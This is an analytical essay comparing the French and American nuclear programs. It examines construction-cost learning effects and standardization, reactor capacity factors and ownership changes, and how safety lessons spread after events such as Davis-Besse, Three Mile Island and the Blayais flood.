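Cost is overnight cost per kilowatt and time is construction time. H is a Herfindahl index of the reactor models under construction in the country when work on the reactor began. The other factors include reactor size, the number of reactors under construction, nuclear accidents and a time trend. Cost, time and experience are in logarithms, so their coefficients are elasticities, the percentage change in cost or time for a 1 percent change in the variable.

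The two equations are needed because a utility can pay more to finish sooner, while a new safety rule during construction can raise both cost and time. In the second case, an ordinary regression would attribute some of the rule's direct cost to the delay.

The study therefore uses expected growth in electricity demand as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects cost only through construction time. Expected demand growth speeds or slows construction, and the analysis assumes that it has no other effect on a plant's cost.

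That assumption may not hold, because when every utility expects rapid growth, they compete for the same engineers and heavy components, which could raise costs directly. Controlling for the number of reactors under construction removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

In the baseline version, a 10 percent longer construction time raises overnight cost by about 20 percent, a large effect given that overnight cost excludes interest. The estimate is uncertain, because adding each country's stock of nuclear patents as a measure of innovation reduced the effect to about 11 percent and left it only weakly significant. By these estimates, the 31 percent delay attributed to the Three Mile Island accident raised American costs by between a third and 70 percent.

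A 1 percent larger stock of patents was associated with 1.4 percent higher costs. The study's explanation is that most innovation in reactors was done to meet the demands of safety regulators. But patents accumulate steadily, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes over time.

The main result concerns experience, with the reactors already completed in a country divided into four groups by whether the same architect-engineer had built them and whether they were the same model. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 1 percent level.

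| Earlier reactors | Direct effect on cost | Effect on construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Same architect-engineer, same model | −0.142* | 0.009 |
| Same architect-engineer, other models | 0.025 | 0.026* |
| Other architect-engineers, same model | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Other architect-engineers, other models | −0.068 | 0.141* |

Experience made reactors cheaper only when the same architect-engineer had built the same model before. Experience with other models was associated with longer construction times. Neither an architect-engineer's total experience across all models nor all builders' combined experience with one model brought a significant saving.

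This helps explain why the United States gained so little from the size of its fleet. The study distinguishes 14 American models and six French ones, by type of cooling system and containment. The most common American model, a Westinghouse four-loop reactor in a large dry containment building, had 21 units, more than the 18 in EDF's largest series. American companies repeated reactor models, but less often with the same architect-engineer. The average French reactor followed about nine others of the same model by the same architect-engineer, while the average American reactor followed about two.

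The finding depends heavily on France, where one architect-engineer, EDF, repeated models far more often than any American firm did. The equations account for a constant difference between the countries and a shared trend over time, but they cannot fully rule out that something else about the French program, which changed with the length of each series, made reactors cheaper.

### How much did a repeat save?

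Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimates imply that the second reactor of a model built by the same architect-engineer costs about 8 percent less than the first. They report 12.4 percent, but that figure comes from an elasticity of about −0.124, the sum of the direct effect of experience on cost and its small effect through construction time (−0.142 + 1.933 × 0.009). This elasticity means that a 1 percent increase in experience lowers cost by about 0.124 percent. Going from one reactor to two doubles experience, which multiplies cost by 2 to the power −0.124, or 0.918.

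The equation in the 2013 working paper leaves some doubt about this reading, because it shows the experience counts without logarithms. With plain counts, each additional reactor would have cut cost by about 13 percent, and the fifteenth of a model would have cost 86 percent less than the first. Neither the French nor the American record shows savings like that. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's 2014 slides label the counts as logarithms. The first reactor of a model has no predecessors, though, and zero has no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add one to every count, which gives the 8 percent saving.

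The paper also tests a formula in which savings come early and level off. It uses one divided by one plus the number of earlier reactors, instead of the logarithm. By that formula the second reactor costs about 14 percent less than the first, so the printed 12.4 percent lies between the two formulas' results. The formulas agree for longer series, and in both the tenth reactor costs about a quarter less than the first.

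Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's 2015 study in *Energy Policy* found that experience lowers costs only when the same architect-engineer builds the same model. The abstract repeats this finding without a percentage, but the study's baseline equation implies that costs fall 8 percent with each doubling of that experience.

At that rate, having nine earlier reactors instead of two makes the average French reactor about 14 percent cheaper than the average American one. That accounts for a small part of the cost gap between the two countries in the 1980s, when some American reactors cost several times as much as French ones.

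The rate also implies that the last pair of EDF's largest series, CP1, should have cost about 30 percent less than the first, but the audited figures show a fall of only 7 percent. If the estimate is right, something else raised the cost of French reactors by about a third over the same five years. Berthélemy's *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors?* reaches a similar conclusion. After allowing for reactor size, repetition and the extra cost of first units, it finds that French costs rose faster than the audit suggests, because savings from EDF's repetition hid part of the increase.

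### Did it help to build fewer models at once?

Experience accumulates over years, but standardization could also save money immediately. When most of the reactors under construction are alike, suppliers can make components in larger batches and the regulator has fewer designs to review. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measure how alike the reactors are with the Herfindahl index, which is 1 for a country building only one model and about 0.17 for a country building six models in equal numbers.

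The average index was 0.15 for American reactors and 0.47 for French ones, which corresponds to between six and seven equally common models in the United States and about two in France. In the baseline version, moving from the American to the French average shortens construction by about 17 percent, which in turn lowers cost by about 30 percent. Both figures assume that the index enters the equations as a plain number, which is how the 2014 slides label it.

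The 30 percent figure leaves out the index's direct effect on cost because that effect is not statistically significant in the baseline, though it is positive in every version. The table shows how the effect of moving from the American to the French index changes when the direct effect is included and when the other variables are changed.

| Version | Construction time | Cost, through construction time only | Cost, including the direct effect |
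|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −17% | −30% | −19% |
| With patents | −17% | −18% | −7% |
| With a separate trend for each country | −12% | −25% | +12% |

In the last version, the direct effect is statistically significant and outweighs the saving from faster construction. The paper states that its results "remain unchanged" in this test. That is true of construction time, which the index clearly affects in every version. The cost saving is much less certain, and depends on which effects one counts and how one allows for changes over time.

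Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also examined construction times, but not costs, in six countries: the United States, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In this sample, the same change in the index shortens construction by 9 to 14 percent. But low variety did not guarantee fast construction. The United Kingdom had the highest average index of the six, 0.86, and took more than eight years to build a reactor. Japan had a lower index than France and took about four years.

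### Evidence from other countries, and a French learning curve

Most studies of reactor costs have covered only France and the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all reactors ever built. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an article by one of the three from the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favors nuclear power, argues that only the United States had dramatic cost escalation. About a third of the American fleet was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the cost of those plants soared.

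The French audit is consistent with this, since French costs rose far less than American costs. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in the same journal that overnight costs leave out interest, and that early experimental and demonstration reactors distort the trends. Leaving out interest matters most for countries where construction slowed.

American cost data alone show little sign of savings from repetition. In a 2020 study of American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later units of a design tended to cost more than the first. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel do find learning in the United States, because they control for longer construction, accidents and the general trend. An American architect-engineer may well have learned from its first plant and still spent more on its second, because the rules had changed and the work took longer.

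Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear costs and regulation, sees no learning curve in France either. Using the costs collected by Lovering and her colleagues, he argues that the cheapest French plants cost twice as much as the cheapest American ones in real terms. He credits the French success to the absence of an independent regulator and thinks commentators overrate standardization. He thinks voluntary design improvements reduce costs and construction times.

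The gap between the cheapest French and American plants is smaller in Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data, where they cost about 920 euros per kilowatt in France and 600 in the United States. Their data exclude the turnkey plants, whose prices understated the true cost. Still, Devanney is right that France never built as cheaply as American companies did around 1970, and that French costs rose over the program as a whole.

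His view of design changes fits the French record less well. After the 900-megawatt reactors, EDF introduced three new series, and the first pair of each cost more per kilowatt than any later pair. The first P4 pair, at Paluel, cost 32 percent more than the next pair there. The first N4 pair, at Chooz, cost 31 percent more than the second, at Civaux. EDF could spread the extra cost of a new design over four pairs of P4s and six of P'4s, but it built only two pairs of N4s before it stopped ordering reactors.

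## Did the French fleet run better than the US fleet?

French reactors ran better than American ones in the 1980s, and EDF's large sites and the similarity of its plants to one another appear to have helped. American plants then improved so much that since about 2000 they have generated more electricity per unit of capacity than French plants. About half of the American lead in 2001 came from France's heavy dependence on nuclear power, which forces EDF to cut output when demand is low.

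### Learning to run a reactor

Operators usually get better at running a reactor as it ages. In *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability*, Joskow and Rozanski (1977) made an early attempt to measure this improvement and gave two reasons for it. Crews find and fix faults from construction, such as badly installed equipment. They also learn the peculiarities of their reactor and become quicker at maintaining it.

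Operators can also learn from other reactors. The same managers and crews can repeat a job within months if their site has a second reactor, and they can copy a repair that another crew has already worked out on a reactor of the same design elsewhere. How much they gain depends on how many reactors share a site and how similar the plants are, which both depend on the structure of the industry.

*The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester and McCabe, 1993) compared the operating performance of nuclear plants in the United States and France. It found that American plants performed considerably worse than they otherwise would have because utilities had bought several types of light-water reactor and because sites with more than one unit were less common than in France. Lester and McCabe attributed the shortage of larger sites to the fragmentation of the electricity industry,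 since a small utility seldom needed several big reactors in one place. In France, standard designs and large sites both improved performance.

EDF averaged about three reactors per site, while *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) covers 103 American reactors at 65 plants, 29 of which had a single reactor. Even reactors on the same American site could have little in common. Millstone in Connecticut has an 870-megawatt reactor from Combustion Engineering and a 1,156-megawatt one from Westinghouse, so a crew could apply only part of what it learned on one to the other.

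Comparing only two countries makes it hard to tell whether these features were responsible, because much else differed. French reactors were newer on average, a single state company ran them, and American utilities were refitting their plants after the Three Mile Island accident. West Germany is a useful third case because it had many nuclear utilities but almost all its plants came from one designer.

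*International Comparison of LWR Performance* (Beckjord, Golay and colleagues, 1987) draws on data on lost output in six countries from 1975 to 1984 and interviews with people in each industry. In West Germany, 23 utilities took part in nuclear power, and only three owned a plant outright. But Kraftwerk Union, formed from the nuclear businesses of Siemens and AEG, designed and built nearly every plant under turnkey contracts. It also guaranteed how well the plants would run, promising that Krümmel would be available to produce 70 percent of its maximum output in the first year and 75 percent in the second. Plant managers from different utilities met ten to twelve times a year to exchange information.

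West German pressurized-water reactors had an average capacity factor of nearly 80 percent when the American average was slightly below 60 percent, although the technology was essentially the same. Good operation therefore did not require a single national utility. Having a single designer may have helped, but West German plants also had long training programs and lost only about 5 percent of their operating staff each year, so it is unclear how much the designer contributed.

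### Capacity factors since the 1970s

American planners had expected capacity factors of 80 percent or more. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) quotes a low of 52.9 percent in 1982, apparently for the American fleet. Output then rose for most of the next three decades. In Davis and Wolfram's data, American reactors averaged 61 percent of their design capacity in the 1970s and 92 percent in the 2000s.

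The data behind both averages cover only reactors still operating at the start of 2000, so they leave out units that closed in the 1990s, such as Millstone 1 and San Onofre 1. If those units ran worse than the others, the true average for the 1970s was lower than 61 percent. The 92 percent is slightly high as a capacity factor because it measures output against each reactor's original design power, and owners later increased the power of many reactors.

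American operators now run their reactors at or near full power, or not at all. From 1999 to 2009, the average reactor was at full power on 77 percent of days and shut down on 9 percent. On most of the remaining days, it ran at 90 percent or more. A reactor's output in a given year therefore depends mainly on how often it shuts down and for how long. Unplanned shutdowns have become rare. The American fleet had 59 in 2014, a record low according to Power Magazine.

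French capacity factors have been much lower than US ones. In a typical year, EDF has generated about 385 terawatt-hours from a fleet of about 63 gigawatts, a capacity factor of about 70 percent. The figure fell further in 2022, when EDF closed reactors for slow corrosion repairs, which Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, called a quality control issue for which EDF was responsible. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, put the median for reactors worldwide at about 84 percent in the early 2010s.

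### Why French plants generate less

Capacity factor is a poor measure of how well EDF runs its plants because it counts electricity that EDF didn't generate because demand was low as lost output. Nuclear power supplies about a fifth of American electricity, so demand is high enough to keep every reactor at full power even in the middle of the night. In France it supplies about three quarters, so EDF has to reduce the output of its reactors when demand falls, which engineers call load following.

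Beckjord and colleagues dealt with this by using another measure for France and West Germany, the energy availability factor. It adds back the output that a plant could have produced but did not because demand was too low:

availability = (electricity generated + output withheld for lack of demand) ÷ (capacity × hours in the year)

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that generates 6.1 terawatt-hours in a year, and could have generated another 0.9 had there been demand, has a capacity factor of 70 percent but an availability of 80 percent. The two measures were almost the same for American plants.

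Load following appears to have accounted for about half of the American lead in output per kilowatt in 2001. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *An ocean apart?* (2005), the United States had 1.56 times the nuclear capacity of France but generated 1.92 times as much nuclear electricity, or 23 percent more per kilowatt. American plants sold everything they could produce, while EDF used only 90 percent of what its plants could have delivered. If EDF had used all of it, French output would have been 11 percent higher, and the American lead would have fallen to 11 percent.

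French plants ran at about 73 percent of capacity that year and could have reached about 81 percent with enough customers. If American plants ran at about 90 percent, load following accounts for about half of the gap, and the remaining nine points or so came from reactors that were not available to run.

Maintenance rules may explain some of this remaining gap. American regulators make more use of accident probability calculations, which has helped operators do more maintenance while reactors are running. French regulators have encouraged some uses of these calculations, but these calculations are less widespread in France.

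EDF's surplus capacity probably lowered its reactors' availability as well as their use. An American company that owns a reactor and sells its power on the market loses money every hour the reactor is shut down. When EDF has spare reactors, it can often replace the output of a closed one at little extra cost, so it gains less from finishing a repair a week early. If the surplus did lower availability, weak demand accounts for more than half of the gap.

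Standardization is an unlikely cause of the low French figures. South Korea also repeated a standard reactor design, and its fleet has one of the highest capacity factors in the world, according to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*

Even if EDF's operators were not to blame for the unused capacity, French customers still had to pay for it. A reactor that runs at 70 percent of capacity instead of 90 percent spreads its construction cost over fewer kilowatt-hours, which raises the cost of each by 29 percent. This offset some of the advantage France had gained by building more cheaply. But Grubler found that running costs stayed remarkably flat over the life of the program, despite the lower output.

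### How American plants caught up

Most of the American improvement happened without a change of ownership. Reactors that stayed with their utilities were already generating 87 percent of their design capacity in 2000. Economists usually credit learning by doing for most of the rise, and nuclear output around the world followed a similar path in the 1980s and 1990s. Operators had decades to study every piece of equipment, and after 1979 they shared experience through the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

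American utilities had little financial reason to run their reactors well. State commissions let them recover their operating costs and earn a return on their investment however a plant performed. When a reactor was shut down, the utility generated more power from costlier plants and passed the expense on to customers. The commissions could reject these costs but rarely did, because they found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck and did not want to seem to discourage safety precautions.

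Some states tried to change this by rewarding good performance. From 1988, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California received a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour the plant generated, and the plant's capacity factor rose substantially. By the end of 1990, sixty reactors in sixteen states were under some kind of incentive scheme. Studies at the time found mixed results.

A larger change began in the late 1990s, when many states opened electricity generation to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power plants. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 US reactors to independent companies that traded power on wholesale markets. These owners had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns, because most of a plant's costs stay the same whether or not it runs. At a price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with two 1,000-megawatt reactors loses $120,000 in revenue for each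 hour that both are shut down.

**The effect of the sales.** Davis and Wolfram used these sales to measure how much ownership mattered. They assembled monthly output for every reactor in their sample from 1970 to 2009, more than 36,000 observations, and estimated the equation

output = β × sold + age terms + reactor effect + month effect + error

Output is the electricity generated as a percentage of the reactor's design capacity. "Sold" is 1 from the month a reactor passes to an independent company and 0 before that. The reactor effect accounts for permanent differences between reactors, such as their size and manufacturer, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole industry in a given month. The coefficient β measures how much more output rose at reactors that passed to independent companies than at the others.

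Davis and Wolfram estimated a gain of 6.5 percentage points when they included only month effects. The estimate rose to 10.4 points when they added reactor effects, because the reactors that utilities sold had performed somewhat worse than the others in the 1980s and 1990s. Further checks gave results of about 10 points. From a starting point of 87 percent, that gain means about 12 percent more electricity, mainly from shorter shutdowns.

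The estimate is reliable only if the other reactors show how the sold ones would have performed without the sales. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced stricter inspections, ten reactors were shut down for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. The output of those seven might have recovered under any owner, which is one reason to doubt the estimate. But the results were similar when Davis and Wolfram left out the reactors with these long shutdowns.

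State policy also decided most of the sales, so it is less likely that buyers picked reactors that were about to improve. Except in California, utilities sold nuclear plants in every state where regulators had pressed for sales of power plants. The result could even be too low if the remaining utilities copied the new owners' methods. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) also found a significant increase in output after the sales, but it studied the same group of reactors, so it adds little independent evidence.

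Independent owners might have kept reactors running when they should have shut them down. Davis and Wolfram looked for signs of this in automatic emergency shutdowns, which averaged 0.73 per reactor per year between 1999 and 2009. The number fell after the sales, though the fall was not quite statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 5 percent. The measure is crude, as Davis and Wolfram acknowledge, because a plant's safety depends on much more than how often it shuts down automatically.

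The sales explain only a small part of the long American recovery. About 47 percent of the reactors were sold, so a gain of 10 points at each raised the fleet average by about 5 points, compared with a total rise of 31 points since the 1970s.

The sales also concentrated the industry, because a few companies bought many of the reactors. Before the sales, the operator of an average reactor ran fewer than three others. By 2009 it ran more than six, and the three largest companies controlled over a third of American nuclear capacity.

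Davis and Wolfram compared the gains of companies of different sizes to see whether owning more reactors helped. It helped somewhat, but explained very little of the overall increase. The increase probably came mainly from a change in what owners earned by running a plant well. Once a company sold power on the market, it had a reason to shorten its shutdowns even if it owned only one or two reactors.

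An American Nuclear Society survey from the mid-2000s also casts doubt on the benefits of company size. The median capacity factor of the 11 companies with reactors at more than one site was 89.01 percent, more than 1.5 percentage points below the median for all reactors. The survey warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few companies, some of which were still taking over new plants. It was more confident that repeating refueling work on similar hardware helps. This agrees with Lester and McCabe's finding about sites with several reactors, and suggests that a company gains more from two similar reactors at one site than from two in different states.

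American operators became fewer, but their reactors stayed as varied as before. Davis and Wolfram found gains across reactor types, manufacturers and ages, and the World Nuclear Association reports that operators can exceed a 90 percent capacity factor with any major reactor type. A varied fleet can therefore run well, so the penalty that Lester and McCabe measured probably reflected slower improvement rather than a permanent limit. A crew that has run the same reactor for 25 years needs lessons from similar plants less than a crew in its third year does.

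Slow improvement still meant losing a lot of electricity. In a fleet of about 100 gigawatts, every 10 percentage points of capacity factor equal about 88 terawatt-hours a year, as much as eleven 1,000-megawatt reactors produce at a 90 percent capacity factor.

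## How did safety lessons pass from one plant to the next?

A safety lesson spreads only if someone notices an event, works out its cause, tells the other plants and gets them to change. In the United States, nobody told the other plants about a dangerous event in 1977, and the accident at Three Mile Island followed 18 months later. American utilities then set up a shared organization to spread lessons, but each owner still decided how quickly to act on them. In France, EDF handled every step itself and could change a whole series of reactors at once, though it could also delay changes. Serious accidents have been too rare to show which fleet was safer.

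### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. The water in the reactor circuit heated and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, so the reactor kept losing coolant.

The operators misread the event because they trusted one instrument. A pressurized-water reactor has a pressurizer, a tank that holds water with steam above it and controls the pressure in the circuit. Operators normally use its water level to judge how full the circuit is. But the stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level rose while the reactor was losing water, so the crew cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve on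 the same pipe. The plant had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

Much the same happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island 2, this time with the reactor near full power. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) describes how operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 while coolant escaped through a stuck valve for over two hours. Much of the core was out of water for long periods, and the metal casing of about 90 percent of the fuel rods failed. Very little radioactive iodine escaped the plant, but the Commission expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion. It concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators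 had left the emergency pumps running.

Both plants had reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had several warnings before the accident. According to the Kemeny Commission, relief valves had already stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and it had neither told its customers nor stressed the problem in its training. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers urged the company to give operators more precise instructions. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised a similar concern, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him. An NRC official also warned in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. None of these warnings reached the utilities.

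The two reactors came from the same vendor, and the 1977 event closely resembled the later accident, so variety among American plants does not explain this failure. Several people had understood the danger, but neither the vendor nor the regulator made sure that operators at other plants heard about it.

A warning might not have helped Three Mile Island anyway. At Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, the analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. A report could take several months to reach the right person, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere. The utility had also learned little from its own plant. The same relief valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island 2 a year before the accident, and the utility responded by adding an indicator light in the control room.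 The light showed only whether the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed, so it misled the operators during the accident.

The NRC had overlooked the danger too, because its licensing concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. A government study in 1974 had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. American reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the Commission argued that, based on the study's figures, the industry should have expected such an accident.

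Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The Commission was more critical of the operators but also found that their training had left them unprepared. Two crews at different companies made the same mistake, which suggests that the training was more at fault than the individuals.

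### The American repair

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction had joined by the end of 1980. By 1985, INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million a year.

INPO took on the job that nobody had done in 1978. Its staff study events at member plants, decide which ones matter to other plants, and send out reports recommending changes. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities visit each plant regularly, watch people work, and check whether the plant has acted on earlier recommendations. INPO also accredits training programs and helps plants with recurring equipment problems.

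The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to make utilities change anything, so it relies on peer pressure and financial incentives. After each inspection, INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives of the member companies learn how their plants compare. The utilities also insure their plants through a company they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership. The insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

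Competing companies accepted this arrangement because an accident at any one of them would hurt them all. The regulator's licensing freeze after Three Mile Island, for example, also delayed utilities that had never had a serious problem. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of each other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, described safety practices before the accident as appalling, and credited INPO with much of the improvement. Interviews are good evidence of how INPO persuaded companies to change, but weaker evidence of how much safer the plants became, because people who built a system tend to think well of it.

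The most visible change was in training. Between 1979 and 1989, the industry increased its training staff eightfold. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by about two-thirds.

**Fewer unplanned outages.** David and his co-authors tested whether plants ran more reliably after the accident. They looked at unplanned outages because most begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the chain reaction. A scram at high power puts great stress on equipment, and a second failure at that moment could turn a small fault into an accident.

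Counting outages per year can mislead, because a plant that is already shut down cannot have one. David and colleagues instead followed each period of operation from start to finish, 5,349 of them at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, and estimated the risk of an unplanned outage on any given day:

risk on day t = baseline risk on day t × exp(plant-and-period effect + effects of recent maintenance)

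The model assumes the same baseline pattern of risk over a run at every plant. Risk is high in the first days after a restart, levels off, and rises again late in a long run. The maintenance terms adjust for the time since the last refueling and the length of the previous outage. The model also adjusts for a plant's first year of operation, when faults are common. After these adjustments, the plant-and-period effect measures how risky a plant was in a given period compared with others in similar circumstances.

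In the table, the yearly numbers of outages are calculated from the study's totals and percentages.

| 47 US plants | 1976–1979 | 1980–1985 | 1986–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average period of operation (days) | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Outages per year from equipment failure | 292 | 179 | 102 |
| Outages per year from operator error | 49 | 25 | 10 |
| Average risk of unplanned outage (1976–1979 = 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

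Outages from operator error fell faster than those from equipment failure, as one would expect if better training helped. The risk fell significantly at 27 plants and rose significantly at none. Most of the improvement came at the plants that started out worst. At Palisades in Michigan, the risk fell from 2.1 to 0.9 times the 1976–1979 average. Some of this improvement may be chance, since a plant that looks worst over four years has probably also had bad luck.

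The study cannot separate INPO's influence from the regulator's, because every plant came under both at about the same time, leaving none for comparison. Its abstract credits NRC-led efforts. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) likewise treats the accident as a sudden and permanent tightening of federal safety regulation, which came as state commissions were also refusing more often to let utilities recover operating costs. Most of the fall in risk came after 1985, which fits both a slow change in training and habits and the regulator's long shutdowns of badly run plants in the late 1980s.

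Outage risk is also an imperfect guide to the risk of a serious accident. Before the accident, Three Mile Island 1 had the lowest outage risk of the 47 plants, a quarter of the average. It stood next to the reactor that melted down and had the same operator.

### How EDF spread its lessons

EDF was the owner and architect-engineer of all its plants, so it did not need an institute to connect them. Its central engineers could collect reports from every site, decide whether a fault came from the design, and order a change for the whole series. They usually try a modification on one reactor before installing it in the others, often during the long inspections each reactor undergoes every ten years.

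A French order of August 1984 required operators to detect, report and analyze anomalies such as equipment failures and mistakes in applying operating rules, according to a 2024 report by ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority. An international convention set the same requirement for its members ten years later.

EDF can order the same repair across a whole series of reactors. After finding cracks in cooling pipes, it recently decided on what one of its managers, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, called "massive preventive replacement" of the vulnerable sections throughout the P'4 series. In the US, INPO could have recommended the same work, but each owner would have decided whether and when to do it.

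### Cracks in reactor vessel heads

Both countries had to deal with cracking in the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. Metal tubes pass through the head so that control rods can move in and out of the core. Manufacturers made these tubes from Alloy 600, a nickel alloy they expected to resist cracking, but it cracked slowly under the combined effect of hot water and mechanical stress.

Engineers had known of this weakness in steam generator tubes since the 1970s. In September 1991, a tube in the vessel head of Bugey 3, near Lyon, leaked during the pressure test that French rules require every ten years. IRSN (2020), then the French state's technical institute for nuclear safety, describes how EDF responded with a large research program on the alloy. EDF also immediately checked other reactors. The first two, Bugey 4 and Fessenheim 1, had cracks of the same kind, according to an official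 notice in the archive of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation center on nuclear power.

EDF replaced the heads across its fleet over the following years, using a more resistant alloy for the tubes. It also began regularly checking other Alloy 600 parts under a program that it updates every year and submits to the regulator. ASN reports that cracks later appeared in tubes at the bottom of the vessel at Gravelines 1 in 2011 and Cattenom 3 in 2016.

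The news reached the United States quickly. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Pressure Boundary Integrity Issues* identifies Bugey 3 as the first case in a vessel head, but notes that the alloy had already caused trouble at an American plant in 1989, when a pressurizer nozzle leaked at Calvert Cliffs 2. In May 1995, experts from several countries met in Philadelphia to discuss the problem, and the NRC published the 17 papers they presented. But American engineers had concluded that the cracks would run lengthwise along the tubes and leak visibly long before a tube could break. Most owners kept their existing vessel heads and watched for leaks.

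In 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the tubes, which could make a tube break off. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their reactor heads by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its next refueling shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. In an analysis from the time, quoted by the American anti-nuclear group NIRS, the NRC accepted that the added risk could exceed its normal guidelines but judged that it was not "undue". NIRS argues that the NRC should have refused the delay.

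When workers finally inspected the head in March 2002, they found that boric acid in water leaking from a cracked tube had eaten a large hole through about 15 centimeters of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimeter thick was left to hold the pressure. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. An NRC task force later concluded that the utility, the industry and the agency itself had all failed to follow up on what earlier events had shown.

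Everyone involved knew about the cracks, whereas the warnings before Three Mile Island had never reached the operators. The delay this time came in acting on that knowledge. EDF had an advantage because one decision covered every reactor. It was also more cautious, replacing vessel heads when American owners were only watching for leaks. It is hard to say how much of that caution came from being a single owner, because EDF had also found the leak in its own plant, through a test that French rules required.

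### The flood at Blayais

EDF was sometimes slow to act on a warning. The Blayais plant, on the Gironde estuary north of Bordeaux, had a sea wall 5.2 meters high at the front and 4.75 meters along the sides. A safety review in 1998 found that EDF needed to raise the wall to 5.7 meters. The company planned the work for 2000, then postponed it to 2002. On 29 November 1999, the regional authorities wrote to ask EDF why it had postponed the work.

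Four weeks later, on the evening of 27 December, a violent storm and a rising tide pushed water from the estuary over the defenses. The water reached between 5.0 and 5.3 meters, so walls of the recommended height would have been higher than the flood. Parts of the site flooded, including rooms that housed pumps for the emergency cooling of two reactors. The other cooling systems kept working, and the fuel was not damaged.

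People inside EDF had foreseen the event and said what to do about the danger, but the company delayed the work, as Davis-Besse's owner later delayed its inspection. With a single owner, there is no need to persuade dozens of companies, but that owner can still postpone a repair.

After the flood, EDF reassessed the risk at all its sites at the regulator's request, and a separate report set out the work for each one. Standard designs helped little with this, because the height of a flood depends on the river or coast beside the plant. In 2007 the regulator judged that the planned measures should protect the plants well enough. But in 2011, more than eleven years after the flood, ASN listed protection work that EDF had not finished at Cruas, Tricastin, Saint-Alban and Gravelines. ASN also reports that Tricastin and Saint-Alban could not show inspectors the completed checklist from the last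 flood alert.

### Can the safety records be compared?

One American light-water reactor has melted down, at Three Mile Island, and no French one has. But the American fleet has run for roughly twice as many reactor-years as France's pressurized-water reactors. If both fleets had the same underlying risk, one American accident would imply an average of half an accident in France, and the chance of seeing none there would be about 61 percent (e^−0.5). The French record is therefore consistent with the two fleets being equally safe. The comparison also depends on which reactors are counted, since fuel melted in two of France's older gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980.

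Smaller events are more common, but the number recorded depends on what operators choose or have to report. ASN warns that the number of events reported in France is not in itself a measure of safety, and it encourages operators to report more. A rising count may mean that staff have become more open. In the United States, the Kemeny Commission found repeated omissions and poor analysis in the event reports from Three Mile Island 2, so a record that looked clean could also have resulted from careless reporting.

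Severity ratings do not solve the problem, because very different events can receive the same rating. The Blayais flood, which threatened the cooling of two reactors, received a 2 on the 0-to-7 international scale for nuclear events. Two events in France in 2024 also received a 2, and each contaminated one worker's skin or clothing.

Counts of automatic shutdowns are easier to compare because operators can hardly overlook one, but they have become less informative as shutdowns have become rarer. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that unplanned shutdowns at American plants fell nearly tenfold from about 530 in 1985. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has noted that reported incidents in general are now often too few for meaningful statistics.

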